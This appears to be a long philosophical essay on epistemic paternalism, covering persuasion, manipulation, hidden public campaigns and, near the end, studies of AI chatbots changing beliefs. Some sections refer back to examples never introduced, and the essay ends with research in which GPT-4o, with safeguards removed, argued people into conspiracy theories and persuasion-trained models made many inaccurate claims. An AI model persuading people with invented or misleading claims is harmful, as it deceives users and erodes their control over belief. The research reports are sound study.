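Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic if it is motivated by distrust of her agency, conveys that distrust and intrudes on matters that are hers to decide. The distrust may concern her judgement or her will. For example, Rui may doubt that Ines will realise how hard it is to move alone, or he may expect her to realise it and go anyway.

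According to Mitchell and Douglas, Tsai also worries that reasons offered too early can keep a person from engaging directly with the considerations that matter most. A philosophy teacher might hold back her opinion for the same reason, until her students have thought about an idea themselves. Once Rui has presented his case, Ines may spend the week answering him, when she might otherwise have started by asking whether she still wants to be a nurse. Rui has also decided for her when she will start thinking about the question, which Mitchell and Douglas count as a further loss of autonomy.

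They think arguing with someone too late can be even more disrespectful. If Ines has already accepted the job and given up her flat, Rui is telling her that she *has* chosen badly, and he may make her doubt her ability to run her life. This seems right if he is only repeating what he could have said a month earlier. But if he has just learned that the Norwegian hospital is about to close, he should tell her, however late it is.

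The speaker's relationship with the hearer also matters. In Mitchell and Douglas's example, Bertha has just found out she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, who barely knows her, has a strong opinion and excellent arguments for it. A close friend might be entitled to raise them unasked, but Alice isn't. Similarly, Ines could reasonably put up with more from Rui than from a nurse on another ward who had heard about her plans in the lift.

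Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that giving someone reasons can be objectionable, but thinks it is objectionable because it goes against the person's will. This view seems to handle some cases better than Tsai's. Suppose Ines asks her friends to wait a week before telling her what they think, but Rui emails her his arguments the next morning because he finds the question fascinating. He has complete confidence in her judgement, yet she still has a complaint, much like the patient whose doctor told her a diagnosis she had asked not to hear. If she instead asks Rui for his honest opinion and he says that she has never coped well alone, she may be hurt, but she can hardly object to his telling her.

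Bondy (2024) argues in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?* that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it must be *epistemically* paternalistic. This fits Rui fairly well. He tries to change what Ines does only by changing what she believes, not by hiding her passport. But he wants her beliefs about Norway to be accurate mainly so that she won't be miserable there, which makes his motives as mixed as those of a judge who keeps evidence from a jury.

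Bondy also argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. Galley similarly holds that Tsai's examples are paternalistic because of factors unrelated to persuasion as a method. Mitchell and Douglas would still count Rui's phone call as rational persuasion if his reasons convince Ines. They disagree partly about what the term "rational persuasion" covers, since all of them could accept that Rui shouldn't have rung so soon and that the quality of his arguments isn't the problem. The definition has some practical importance, because someone who believes that rational persuasion is always respectful may check that his arguments are sound and forget to ask whether this is the time to make them.

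### Distrust and silence

Rui could avoid all these objections by saying nothing, but Galley argues that deciding *not* to persuade someone can also be paternalistic. He imagines David, a professor on his way to give a lecture about vaccine misinformation, who gets talking to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David is about to give her the arguments from his lecture, but he concludes that she is incapable of weighing them and drops the subject.

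Galley thinks David treats Rebecca as something to manage instead of someone to reason with. Galley compares her with Tim, an alcoholic whose family confronts him about his drinking. The family distrusts his will but must have some faith in his judgement, or they wouldn't bother giving him reasons. A family that considered the conversation pointless would distrust his judgement too. So Galley argues that we have a prima facie obligation not to give up on persuading people just because we distrust their ability to respond to moral reasons.

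This is a good reply to anyone who thinks distrust alone makes persuasion worse than silence, since people can keep quiet out of distrust too. Galley's stronger claim, that David's silence is paternalistic, is harder to accept. Rebecca still makes her own decision about vaccines and has lost only a conversation she never asked for. Galley says David has substituted his judgement of her rational abilities for her own, but people judge each other's rational abilities whenever they decide whom to argue with. Galley also limits his thesis to moral and political questions. Rebecca's decision affects her child, whereas Ines's move is mostly her own affair, so Rui has less of an obligation to speak up than David does.

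Elsewhere in the dissertation, Galley considers the worry that persuaders get people to defer when they should decide for themselves. He replies that a speaker who doesn't expect his hearer to see how his reasons support his conclusion isn't persuading her. But a persuader can make a subtler mistake by expecting her to see the force of his reasons while leaving her no room to argue back. Rui would do this if he said to Ines, "Stop arguing and think about what I've said, and you'll see that I'm right." Galley says that such a speaker has an "authoritative air". Rui doesn't prevent Ines from reasoning, but he expects her to respond to his reasons while refusing to respond to hers.

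In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall argues that even a tactful persuader may find it hard to avoid disrespect. Marshall assumes that people maintain many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as staying on good terms with their friends, and that they see these beliefs as evidence of their good sense. A persuader who ignores the personal reasons is insensitive, one who mentions them is insulting, and one who quietly works on them is manipulative.

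Although Marshall writes about politics, the argument also covers other beliefs with these features. Suppose Ines announced after her divorce that she was going to start again abroad, and it would now embarrass her to back out. Rui can act as though the embarrassment didn't matter, tell her she is going out of pride, or casually mention a job in Porto that would let her change her mind without losing face. The last option needn't be manipulative, because he could happily admit why he mentioned the job, and she might thank him. Marshall doesn't think political persuasion is generally impermissible, and adds that fully informed, rational consent can remove the disrespect.

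### Finding out who one will become

Suppose Rui waits a month, tells Ines everything he knows and listens to her answers. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, gives him a further reason to hesitate. Following the philosopher L. A. Paul, Akhlaghi calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes her core preferences and values. Becoming a parent is a standard example, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists moving to a new country as another.

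Akhlaghi asks when someone may try to stop another person from choosing such an experience. Akhlaghi argues that the answer can't depend on facts that nobody can know beforehand: whether the experience would change her for the worse, whether stopping her is in her best interests, or whether going ahead would maximise her expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes to her, weighted by their probability). Rui may have lived in Oslo and hated it, but Ines has a different history and might love it. Even if he could predict how she would change, he would have to choose between what she wants now and what she would want then. If living in Norway made her prefer solitude, it isn't clear that he should judge the move by her present love of company.

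Akhlaghi concludes that people have a right to revelatory autonomy, the right to decide for themselves whether to discover who they will become through a transformative choice. He bases it on the value of self-making. Ines can't control who she will become in Norway, but if she decides for herself to find out, she plays a part in making the person she becomes. Others may interfere only if something outweighs this right, as the victims' lives plainly would if someone wanted to go on a killing spree to find out what it is like. The right is stronger when a choice is more likely to change someone's identity and values, so it takes more to justify interfering with a decision to go to university than with a decision to try a cheeseburger.

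Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference. Rui's arguments may respect Ines's ability to reason, but Akhlaghi thinks they can still fail to respect her authorship of this decision if Rui offers them too early or too forcefully, or talks as though he knew what living in Norway would be like *for her*. Rui would be claiming knowledge he doesn't have if he said "You'll be lonely", but not if he said "The rents are high". According to Christ's College, Cambridge, Akhlaghi accepts that it can be permissible to give people facts when they ask for advice.

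Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, agree that interfering with such choices, even by persuasion, is justified less often than people tend to think. But they deny that Akhlaghi has discovered a new right. They complain that he says little in its defence beyond that it is highly plausible and rests on the value of self-making. They also argue that it covers the wrong choices, because it can't apply to many transformative choices and would apply to many others that are unlikely to transform anyone. For instance, Ines's choice of which flat to rent in Lisbon is also up to her, though the flat probably won't change who she is.

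Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald add that our ignorance of the future is at least as much a problem for Akhlaghi's account as for the answers he rejects. Akhlaghi gives the example of a friend who wants to mutilate himself, and says that our reasons to protect the friend from gratuitous harm outweigh the friend's right. But to call the mutilation harm, we have to judge how the friend's life would go afterwards, and Akhlaghi had argued that we can't know this about transformative choices.

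Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, is more sympathetic. He argues that people also have a right *not* to undergo transformative experiences, which he too bases on self-authorship. In a footnote, he points out that Akhlaghi doesn't say what kind of right revelatory autonomy is. It surely includes a liberty, because Ines has no duty to stay in Lisbon. But her freedom to go doesn't show that Rui has a duty not to argue with her.

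If Silver is right, Ines would have a similar complaint against an enthusiastic cousin who kept pressing her to leave when she wanted to stay. In both cases, what matters is that she makes the decision, whether or not she discovers a new self by making it. Hearing an objection doesn't stop her from deciding. When Akhlaghi explains how an argument can infringe the right, he mentions bad timing, excessive force and pretended knowledge, which are also faults in advice about buying a sofa. These faults matter more when someone is deciding whether to emigrate, and confident predictions about her life are less justified, but we don't need a new right to explain either point.

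### What Rui may say

Suppose Rui gives Ines a few days and then asks whether she would like to hear his worries. She says yes. He tells her about the winters and the rents, mentions the nurses who are happy in Norway, and says he doesn't know how she would find it. When she disagrees, he listens, and sometimes she convinces him. He still badly wants her to stay. She seems to have nothing to complain about, so hoping to change someone's mind can't be the problem in itself.

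Few conversations go this well, but some faults are easier to excuse than others. If Ines has to sign the contract tomorrow, Rui can't wait for her to think it over first. If he doubts her judgement but keeps that to himself and answers her fairly, she loses very little. The omission of the five nurses is harder to excuse than pushiness, which she could ask a friend to stop, because she can't ask for information she doesn't know is missing.

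An invitation makes a big difference, but it can't always be necessary. If Rui learns that the Norwegian hospital has stopped paying its staff, Ines would certainly want to know, and she can't ask about something she has no reason to suspect. If it were always wrong to offer reasons unasked, Rui couldn't tell her, and she would have less control over what she believes. Her claim to that control protects her against people taking over her judgement, which someone doesn't do just by disagreeing with her.

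The viewer's friend can therefore tell him that he trusts the presenter because of the presenter's voice, though this may offend him. Galley borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, who imagines his wife Maria praising his jasmine vine and wonders whether she really likes it or is just in a good mood because she found a coin in a vending machine. Explaining away Maria's opinion like this would diminish her, and the friend does something similar when she attributes the viewer's opinion to a deep voice. But she also gives him a chance to reply that she is wrong, or to listen more carefully next time, which he wouldn't get if she invited him to dinner instead.

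## Weighing control over belief against better outcomes

Suppose the friend tries the honest method and warns the viewer about his weakness for deep voices, but he laughs and says he'll watch anyway. She can then let the presenter mislead him or go back to the dinner invitation. Enoch's argument gives her a reason against the invitation, but it doesn't establish how strong that reason is, or whether she should be weighing it at all.

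### Manipulating one person to protect five

Lena learns that a hoaxer is about to send five strangers forged news reports that will convince them their mayor is dying. She doesn't know who the five are, so she can't warn them. But she knows Omar, who runs the mailing service the hoaxer uses. She has told Omar about the plan, and he doesn't believe her. If she forged an email to make Omar think the hoaxer was about to cheat him, he would close the hoaxer's account that afternoon. Nothing else is at stake.

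If control over one's beliefs is a good to promote, like health, Lena should forge the email, because five people will keep their control and only one will lose some of his. Consequentialists reason this way even about killing. Rawling explains in *Deontology* that they think you may have to kill an innocent person yourself if that is the only way to minimise such killings by others.

The answer is less clear if there is a pro tanto reason against each act of manipulation. Lena then has a reason not to deceive Omar and reasons to help the five, and the answer depends on their relative strength. If her reason not to manipulate Omar is only as strong as her reason to prevent one manipulation by somebody else, her reasons to help the five outweigh it, but they don't if it is ten times as strong.

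Even if the five outweigh Omar, Lena should use an honest method if one would work, and if she deceives him she probably owes him an apology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* contrasts this with the view that manipulation is only presumptively wrong. On that view, an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb may have no moral reason to prefer an honest method. But Omar has only trusted a customer, so it is hard to see what would defeat the presumption in his case.

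If Omar's claim is a constraint, Lena may not forge the email, even though more people will be manipulated as a result. If manipulating people is wrong, it seems odd that Lena must act in a way that leads to five times as much of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls this the paradox of deontology, after the family of moral theories that include constraints.

Some philosophers reply that wrongs to different people can't be added up, because nobody suffers the total. But if wrongs don't add up, harms presumably don't either. Five deaths would then be no worse than one, and we would have no reason to object to switching a runaway trolley from a track with one worker on it to a track with five. Others reply that each person's duty is about what she does herself. Critics find this self-absorbed, since Lena would be putting her own innocence ahead of the interests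 of five strangers.

A better argument starts from Omar. Many defenders of constraints believe that people have a right not to be used, without their consent, merely as a means to good results. This would explain why a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five dying ones. These philosophers usually have in mind people's bodies, labour and talents, but a defender of epistemic autonomy could add their judgement, because Lena's plan works only by using Omar's judgement to get an account closed. Suppose she could instead stop the hoax by cutting the power to the mailing service, which would also keep Omar from receiving a newsletter he wanted to read. This seems much easier to justify, because although he would lose some evidence, her plan would have worked just as well if he had never subscribed.

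This argument doesn't help the viewer, because the right not to be used protects people from being used for somebody else's benefit, and his friend wants to benefit him. A constraint against paternalism needs a different basis. The obvious one is sovereignty, which entitles him to decide whether to trade some control over his beliefs for more accurate ones.

Few people would keep to either constraint regardless of the consequences. If the hoaxer's reports were going to persuade five diabetics to stop taking insulin, Lena should obviously forge the email. Many deontologists therefore accept *threshold* constraints, which give way when respecting them would have bad enough consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fixed threshold from a sliding one, which is higher for more serious wrongs. A sliding threshold suits belief better, because manipulation ranges from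 one forged email to years of indoctrination, but nobody has a precise way to set it. In practice, a threshold constraint can look like a very heavy pro tanto reason, though a modest surplus of good over harm never overrides the constraint.

### A vaccine campaign in numbers

A health department wants people to believe that a new vaccine is safe, which it is. In an open campaign, the department's doctors would explain the trial results under its name, and 20 of every 100 people who saw the campaign would come to believe that the vaccine is safe. Alternatively, the department could secretly pay hairdressers, publicans and radio hosts to praise the vaccine as though nobody had asked them to. This hidden campaign would convince 35 people in every 100. (All of these figures are invented.)

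If the open campaign counts as no interference and the hidden one as an interference with each of the 100 people it reaches, the hidden campaign produces 15 more true beliefs and 100 more interferences. It is then better only if one true belief outweighs 100/15, or about 6.7, interferences. The department might object that the 65 people who took no notice of the radio host have lost nothing. If only the 35 people who changed their minds were interfered with, a true belief has to outweigh 35/15, or about 2.3, interferences.

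The department could go further and count only the 15 people the doctors wouldn't have convinced. A true belief would then only need to be worth more than one interference. But the hidden campaign also steers the other 20, which is harder to excuse because the doctors could have convinced them honestly.

Even someone who rejects this kind of calculation can learn from it that a better open campaign greatly weakens the case for a hidden one. If clearer leaflets helped the doctors convince 30 people instead of 20, the hidden campaign would produce only five more true beliefs than the open one. To justify the hidden campaign, each of those five beliefs would have to outweigh 20 interferences, or seven if only interferences that change someone's mind count.

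Nobody knows how many true beliefs it takes to outweigh one interference, and Ahlstrom-Vij proposed his alignment condition partly to avoid such weighing. Still, someone who thinks that control over belief is a good to promote will accept this kind of calculation and argue about the number. Someone who thinks there is a pro tanto reason against each interference can use it too, as long as the number reflects the difference between interfering with a person and failing to inform her.

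A defender of a constraint rejects weighing some people's losses against other people's gains as if they all belonged to one person. Suppose Joan hears the radio host, isn't convinced, and later finds out that the department paid him. She asks why it hid from her who was really speaking. The fact that 15 other people now have a true belief about a vaccine doesn't answer her complaint. One of those 15 could also complain that, although she gained a true belief, nobody asked her whether she would accept it on those terms.

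The sum also comes out the same for a village of 100 people and a country of 100 million. On a threshold view, size could matter, because a hidden campaign that would save ten thousand lives might be permissible even though one that would spare a village a few days of illness is not. But the national campaign also deceives a million times as many people, and it is unclear how much the threshold should rise with the number deceived. In any case, the justification would rest mostly on the lives saved and very little on the true beliefs.

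### Bullock's dilemma

Bullock thinks this is a general problem for epistemic paternalists. They need to explain why better beliefs are valuable enough to justify interfering with people, and she argues that neither available explanation works.

Defenders of epistemic paternalism could say that better beliefs improve people's lives. Epistemic paternalism is then just ordinary paternalism that works by changing beliefs. Bullock compares it with "good night's sleep" paternalism. If sleep and healthy teeth both matter because they contribute to wellbeing, it would be arbitrary to interfere for the sake of people's sleep but never their teeth. It would be equally arbitrary to interfere only for the sake of true beliefs, because false ones are sometimes better for people. A sugar pill can relieve a patient's symptoms if she thinks it is a real drug. Some patients develop side effects because their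 doctor warned them to expect them, and a flattering view of oneself may help prevent depression. US officials have spread falsehoods about drugs, such as the claim that crack cocaine is instantly addictive. If those falsehoods improved people's lives, a paternalist who cares about wellbeing couldn't condemn them for making people less informed.

Epistemic paternalists could instead say that better beliefs are valuable whether or not they improve people's lives. Bullock imagines someone playing you physics lectures while you sleep, so that you wake up knowing some quantum mechanics. The subject doesn't interest you, and the knowledge makes no difference to your wellbeing. She thinks the loss to your sovereignty clearly matters more than the gain in knowledge, and that you could rightly complain even if you had wanted to learn the subject.

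A defender might reply that some knowledge, such as knowing who your father is, matters far more than this. But if it matters because being wrong about your own family makes your life worse, the defender is appealing to wellbeing again. Bullock herself says that the second half of her dilemma isn't devastating, since someone may still explain how much weight knowledge has in its own right.

The first half challenges the name of the practice more than the practice itself. The health department doesn't need its paternalism to be of a special kind, because it can defend it by saying that the vaccine will keep people well. But it can then no longer offer the reassurance that it would only ever steer people towards the truth.

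Bullock doesn't think that sovereignty always takes priority. She describes Daphne, who might pass on Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited condition. Daphne takes a genetic test, becomes pregnant and then decides that she doesn't want to know the result. The test shows that her children can't have the disease, but she spends her pregnancy preparing for the worst. Bullock thinks that the benefits of telling her probably outweigh the harm of overriding her wish. The main benefit seems to be relief from needless anxiety, which again suggests that wellbeing is what outweighs sovereignty. Her doctor would also have to think about his other patients. If he regularly passes on good news that people have refused to hear, the rest will infer from his silence that their news is bad.

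### Croce's reply

Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, argues that better beliefs can outweigh sovereignty when they make a person more autonomous. He finds two conceptions of autonomy in Feinberg, one as a personal territory and the other as a condition that comes in degrees, and he relies on the second. This condition involves being able to choose rationally and having the opportunity to govern oneself, and it requires virtues such as self-discipline and good judgement.

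In Croce's example, Sarah grew up in a small community whose members all believe that the CIA was behind the 9/11 attacks and the Kennedy assassination. They talk about this only with each other. Sarah moves to a city, where she asks her friend Mary never to discuss the government or the CIA. When Mary finds out what Sarah believes, she invites her to dinner and presents evidence against the theories, along with articles about how such closed groups work. Mary ignores an explicit request, but Croce thinks she is justified because Sarah can now judge such claims better and ask who kept her uninformed. He thinks so even if learning this makes Sarah's life worse, for example by leaving her anxious and estranged from her family, because she is now more autonomous and can decide freely how to manage her own wellbeing. The physics lectures, by contrast, don't make the sleeper any more autonomous,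 so Croce can agree with Bullock about them.

Mary's dinner differs from the friend's because Mary gives Sarah arguments, and Sarah can answer them or leave the table. If Mary had instead secretly rearranged Sarah's news feed until the theories lost their appeal, Sarah would have ended up with many of the same true beliefs, but her judgement probably would not have improved. So Croce's defence covers Mary largely because of her method, and it gives little support to the viewer's friend, whose invitation would leave the viewer as susceptible to deep voices as before.

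Croce also weighs a gain in autonomy against a loss of sovereignty, a trade that a defender of a constraint won't accept. The gain also doesn't remove every reason against interfering. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This may well make her more autonomous overall, but it would still have been better if he had helped her without manipulating her.

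Croce raises a further objection himself. If Sarah needed Mary's help to become autonomous, perhaps she wasn't competent to direct her own inquiry. Bullock's dilemma concerns only competent people, so it wouldn't apply to Sarah. Croce accepts this, because Mary would be justified either way. But he also doubts the competence of Jerry, a recruiter who can't see that he is biased against female applicants, and nearly everyone has some bias they can't see. If such a bias makes a person incompetent, hardly any adults have sovereignty over their own beliefs or are fit to take charge of someone else's.

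### What the person steering has to know

The vaccine calculation assumes that the department can predict how its campaign will affect people's beliefs. The epistemic spillovers Joshi describes are a reason to doubt that it can.

He illustrates them with a murder mystery. Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green and wants to convince Peacock, who is too inclined to suspect Green's former wife, Scarlett, because of their bitter divorce. So he doesn't tell Peacock that Scarlett left the mansion on the evening of the murder, and Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth is the killer. But Peacock knows, as Mustard doesn't, that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. Green had recently discovered that Wadsworth was running an insurance fraud. If Mustard had mentioned that Scarlett was there, Peacock would have worked out that she was involved in the fraud.

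Spillovers can be good as well as bad, since hiding one misleading fact might prevent several mistakes. Joshi expects most of them to be bad, because people are usually good at seeing where evidence points and so are usually worse off without it. He makes an exception for experts who can be confident that the effects will stay within their own field, but experts can rarely be confident of this on questions of public policy. Suppose a climate scientist wins over a sceptic by talking only about the jobs that green energy will create. The sceptic now accepts that climate change is serious, but he may also think that dealing with it will cost nothing. The scientist would need to know about economics to foresee this mistake and judge how much it matters, and she may be no more expert in economics than he is.

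Joshi also draws on Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasting, in which the more accurate forecasters tended to be less certain of their predictions. Someone has to be fairly confident to interfere with another person's inquiry, so the people most willing to do it may be among the least qualified.

This affects the sum whether or not people have a claim to control their beliefs. Suppose the paid praise for the vaccine also teaches people to trust health tips from their hairdressers, and that for every 100 people it reaches, five come to believe in a useless supplement. If those false beliefs are as bad as the true ones are good, the hidden campaign's advantage falls from 15 beliefs to ten, and each has to outweigh more than ten interferences instead of 6.7.

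Joshi suggests that experts look for gentler methods, such as telling people that a misleading piece of evidence exists and that researchers have already taken it into account. Experts then don't have to hide anything, but this works only if people trust them.

### An agency that hides bad findings

Steering people can destroy that trust. Suppose half of all products are safe, and a testing agency declares 90 per cent of the safe ones and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones safe. Out of 1,000 products, it will call 500 safe, of which 450 are safe and 50 are dangerous. Someone who starts out thinking that a product is as likely to be safe as not should therefore be 90 per cent confident that it is safe after hearing the agency say so.

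The agency then decides that the public overreacts to warnings. It starts suppressing half its bad findings and announcing that those products are safe. Its tests produce bad findings about 50 safe products and 450 dangerous ones, so it now misreports its findings on 25 safe products and 225 dangerous ones. In total, it calls 475 safe products and 275 dangerous ones safe. When the agency says a product is safe, people who know about the policy should be only 475/750, or about 63 per cent, confident that it is.

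If the policy stays secret, people will be 90 per cent confident in announcements that are right only 63 per cent of the time. If the policy becomes known, they will sensibly give the agency's assurances much less weight, even when the product is safe and the agency has hidden nothing about it. They can trust its remaining warnings as much as before, since nine out of ten are still correct.

The agency might say that it suppresses only misleading findings. If it suppressed all of its false alarms and nothing else, it would call all 500 safe products and 50 dangerous ones safe, and its assurances would justify about 91 per cent confidence. But if it could tell which alarms were false, it could correct them and publish its reasons. People outside the agency cannot tell whether it has hidden its mistakes or just inconvenient findings.

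Someone who cares only about results should count this loss of trust against the hidden vaccine campaign, because it will affect how people respond to what the department says next. A defender of a constraint can mention it too, but shouldn't rely on it, because Joan would still have a complaint even if the department could be sure that nobody would find out about the payments.

### Those who have the power

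The agency could do so much damage because so many people listened to it. Aird (2022) argues in *A Puzzle of Epistemic Paternalism* that the institutions with the power to steer a whole public's beliefs are the least suited to have that power.

Aird's subject is the false claims that spread during the Covid-19 pandemic, such as the claim that 5G towers spread the virus. Aird accepts that removing posts and banning the people who write them can work, and cites a study which found that the sharing of fake news articles on Facebook fell by 75 per cent after the company stopped fake news sites from advertising. But only governments and very large companies can do such things on the necessary scale. Aird thinks that neither can be relied on to act in people's epistemic interests. Social media companies want to keep people on their sites, and another study found that false stories were 70 per cent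 more likely than true ones to be retweeted. Governments manipulated evidence to justify the Iraq War, and the Chinese government covered up the Tiananmen Square massacre. (Aird also blames a government for the false figure on the "Brexit bus", though it was a campaign group that ran the bus.)

Aird suspects the problem may be unavoidable. If untrustworthy institutions encourage conspiracy theories, people will most need protection from false claims when nobody is fit to provide it. Where institutions are trustworthy, there will be fewer conspiracy theories and less need for anyone to interfere.

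One objection is that a government that silences its critics isn't practising epistemic paternalism, because it isn't trying to improve anyone's beliefs. Aird imagines a government that gains powers of censorship during a pandemic, uses them well, and later turns them on journalists who expose its corruption. The later censorship isn't paternalistic, but the government has the powers only because of a paternalistic policy. Aird is right that this matters, because anyone deciding whether to create such powers has to consider what future officials will do with them.

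Aird goes too far, however, in concluding that false claims can't be effectively combatted. Aird allows that fact-checking may also work, and it doesn't require suppressing anything. It also doesn't follow from the record of powerful institutions that they can never be fit to control information. Judges control information under published rules, though such rules would be much harder to write for everything people say about a virus.

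The viewer's friend has much less power than a platform and knows the viewer much better. So if hidden interference is ever justified, the friend's is more likely to be justified than the platform's.

### What changes the weight

Harm to others is the most common reason for overriding the claim. In Croce's example, Jerry's colleague Kate secretly removes identifying details from the CVs she gives him so that his bias won't affect his choices. Croce points out that even if this isn't justified as a way to improve Jerry's beliefs, it may well be justified as a way to protect the applicants, because Jerry's self-determination doesn't outweigh their right to a fair assessment. The health department could similarly argue that unvaccinated people may infect others.

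But this justifies preventing the harm, which often doesn't require changing anyone's mind. Kate can protect the applicants without changing Jerry's opinion of women. If nurses might infect their patients, a hospital can openly require the nurses to be vaccinated and let them think what they like about the vaccine. This restricts what they do but leaves them free to examine the evidence and criticise the rule.

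Age matters because young children can't yet direct their own inquiries. Parents may choose what a six-year-old reads without having to show that disaster would otherwise follow. Competence develops gradually and at different rates across subjects, so a 15-year-old may need little guidance about music but a lot about diets she finds online. Children also have an interest in becoming adults who can judge for themselves. A father who keeps a frightening book from his daughter until she is older takes away little of her control over her beliefs, but if he teaches her never to listen to anyone outside the family, she may lose some of that control for life.

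An adult's prior consent, by contrast, can remove her complaint altogether. But she has to consent to the interference, not just to its goal. Irving knows that Tonya has decided to leave her partner, but she hasn't given him permission to manipulate her. If she had told him, "Do whatever it takes to stop me going back, even if I beg you", he would have a much better defence. Consent is harder to interpret when people change their minds. Suppose the viewer asked his friend last week to keep him away from the presenter, and tonight he wants to watch. If he also told her then to ignore any change of mind, she has some reason to follow his earlier request. Otherwise she should assume he has withdrawn it.

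An interference is also easier to justify if the person can undo it. The health department could reveal after a month whom it had paid and publish the trial results. People could then reconsider, and those who still trusted the vaccine would have better reasons to. This wouldn't excuse the deception, but it would limit how long the department controlled the evidence people had. Interferences are hardest to undo when they make people unwilling to reconsider, for instance by convincing them that everyone who disagrees is lying.

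Finally, it matters how central the belief is to the person's life. Being steered into a true belief matters little if the belief is about a shop's opening hours, but much more if it is about God or whether to stay married. Enoch gives careers and relationships as examples of matters where it is valuable to be the author of one's own decisions, and people's beliefs about such matters shape what they decide.

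But the more central a belief is to someone's life, the worse it also is to be wrong about it. A woman's brother might think her faith matters too much for him to leave her in error, while she thinks its importance is a reason for her to decide for herself. Yet he is least entitled to assume that he knows what would be better for her on questions of this kind. If he hides her prayer book and she slowly loses her faith, he has decided one of the main questions of her life without her knowing that anyone else was involved. The importance of the question gives him a good reason to talk to her about it for as long as she is willing to listen.

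## AI systems that change what people believe

An AI chatbot can talk with millions of people at once about their beliefs, for as long as each person is willing to listen. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of writing. If a chatbot changes people's minds by giving them good evidence, it's hard to see what a defender of epistemic autonomy could object to.

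### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether talking with an AI could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed the model to respond to that evidence and reduce the belief of some participants, while the others chatted with it about an unrelated topic.

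Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

Suppose Kofi thinks the US government blew up the twin towers, and his reason is that burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. A chatbot replies that the steel didn't have to melt for the towers to fall, because steel loses about half its strength at temperatures an ordinary building fire can reach. Kofi can look this up, argue back or close the window. Nobody has lied to him or hidden anything, and if he changes his mind, it will be because of a relevant fact.

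The researchers chose in advance which way his belief should move, so this is steering. But Rui also hoped to change Ines's mind, and that alone gave her no grounds for complaint. Selective argument is a more serious worry, because a model instructed to lower someone's belief might leave out whatever supports it. The conversations didn't reduce belief in the few cases where participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, which is somewhat reassuring.

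Later experiments suggest that the effect came mainly from the evidence. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 955 people and told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well either way, so people weren't just deferring to a machine they took to be impartial.

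In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued against the theory with some participants and for it with others. With its safeguards removed, it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the results were similar with the safeguards on. Participants also rated the model more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy.

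So Kofi's good reasoning doesn't protect him as much as it seemed to. If the chatbot had invented a laboratory report about explosives in the rubble, he might have responded just as sensibly and ended up further from the truth. He is like readers who trust a web page because of its layout and believe the truth only because the editor happened to be honest.

But truth did have some advantage. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A second conversation that corrected the false claims also reversed the beliefs those claims had created. So people mostly need a chatbot that doesn't make things up, and they can't identify one by how much they enjoy talking to it.

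### Persuasion and accuracy

An AI company or a political campaign might care more about persuading people than about being accurate. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how much each conversation changed people's agreement with a political statement.

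Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so. Tailoring its arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive strategy was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A model that combined the most effective methods moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

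Persuasion is supposed to leave people free to examine what they are told, but this is harder to do when claims come quickly. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a proposed court reform and it makes 25 factual claims in ten minutes. If 30 per cent are inaccurate, they have heard seven or eight inaccurate claims and don't know which ones. Checking each claim for five minutes would take over two hours. They also can't protect themselves by discounting factual claims in general, as they might learn to discount a speaker's deep voice, because that would make them a worse thinker.

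People in a study read arguments they would ignore at home, so a chatbot may be less persuasive in ordinary life. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy would still give developers a reason to distrust persuasiveness as a goal, even when they are sure their cause is right. A health department that trained a chatbot to promote a safe vaccine as persuasively as possible might get one that made false claims about it.

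### The developers' rules

The companies that build AI systems publish rules for how those systems should treat people's beliefs. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview" and to care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

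The constitution allows Claude to influence people's beliefs by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also offers a test for manipulation: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

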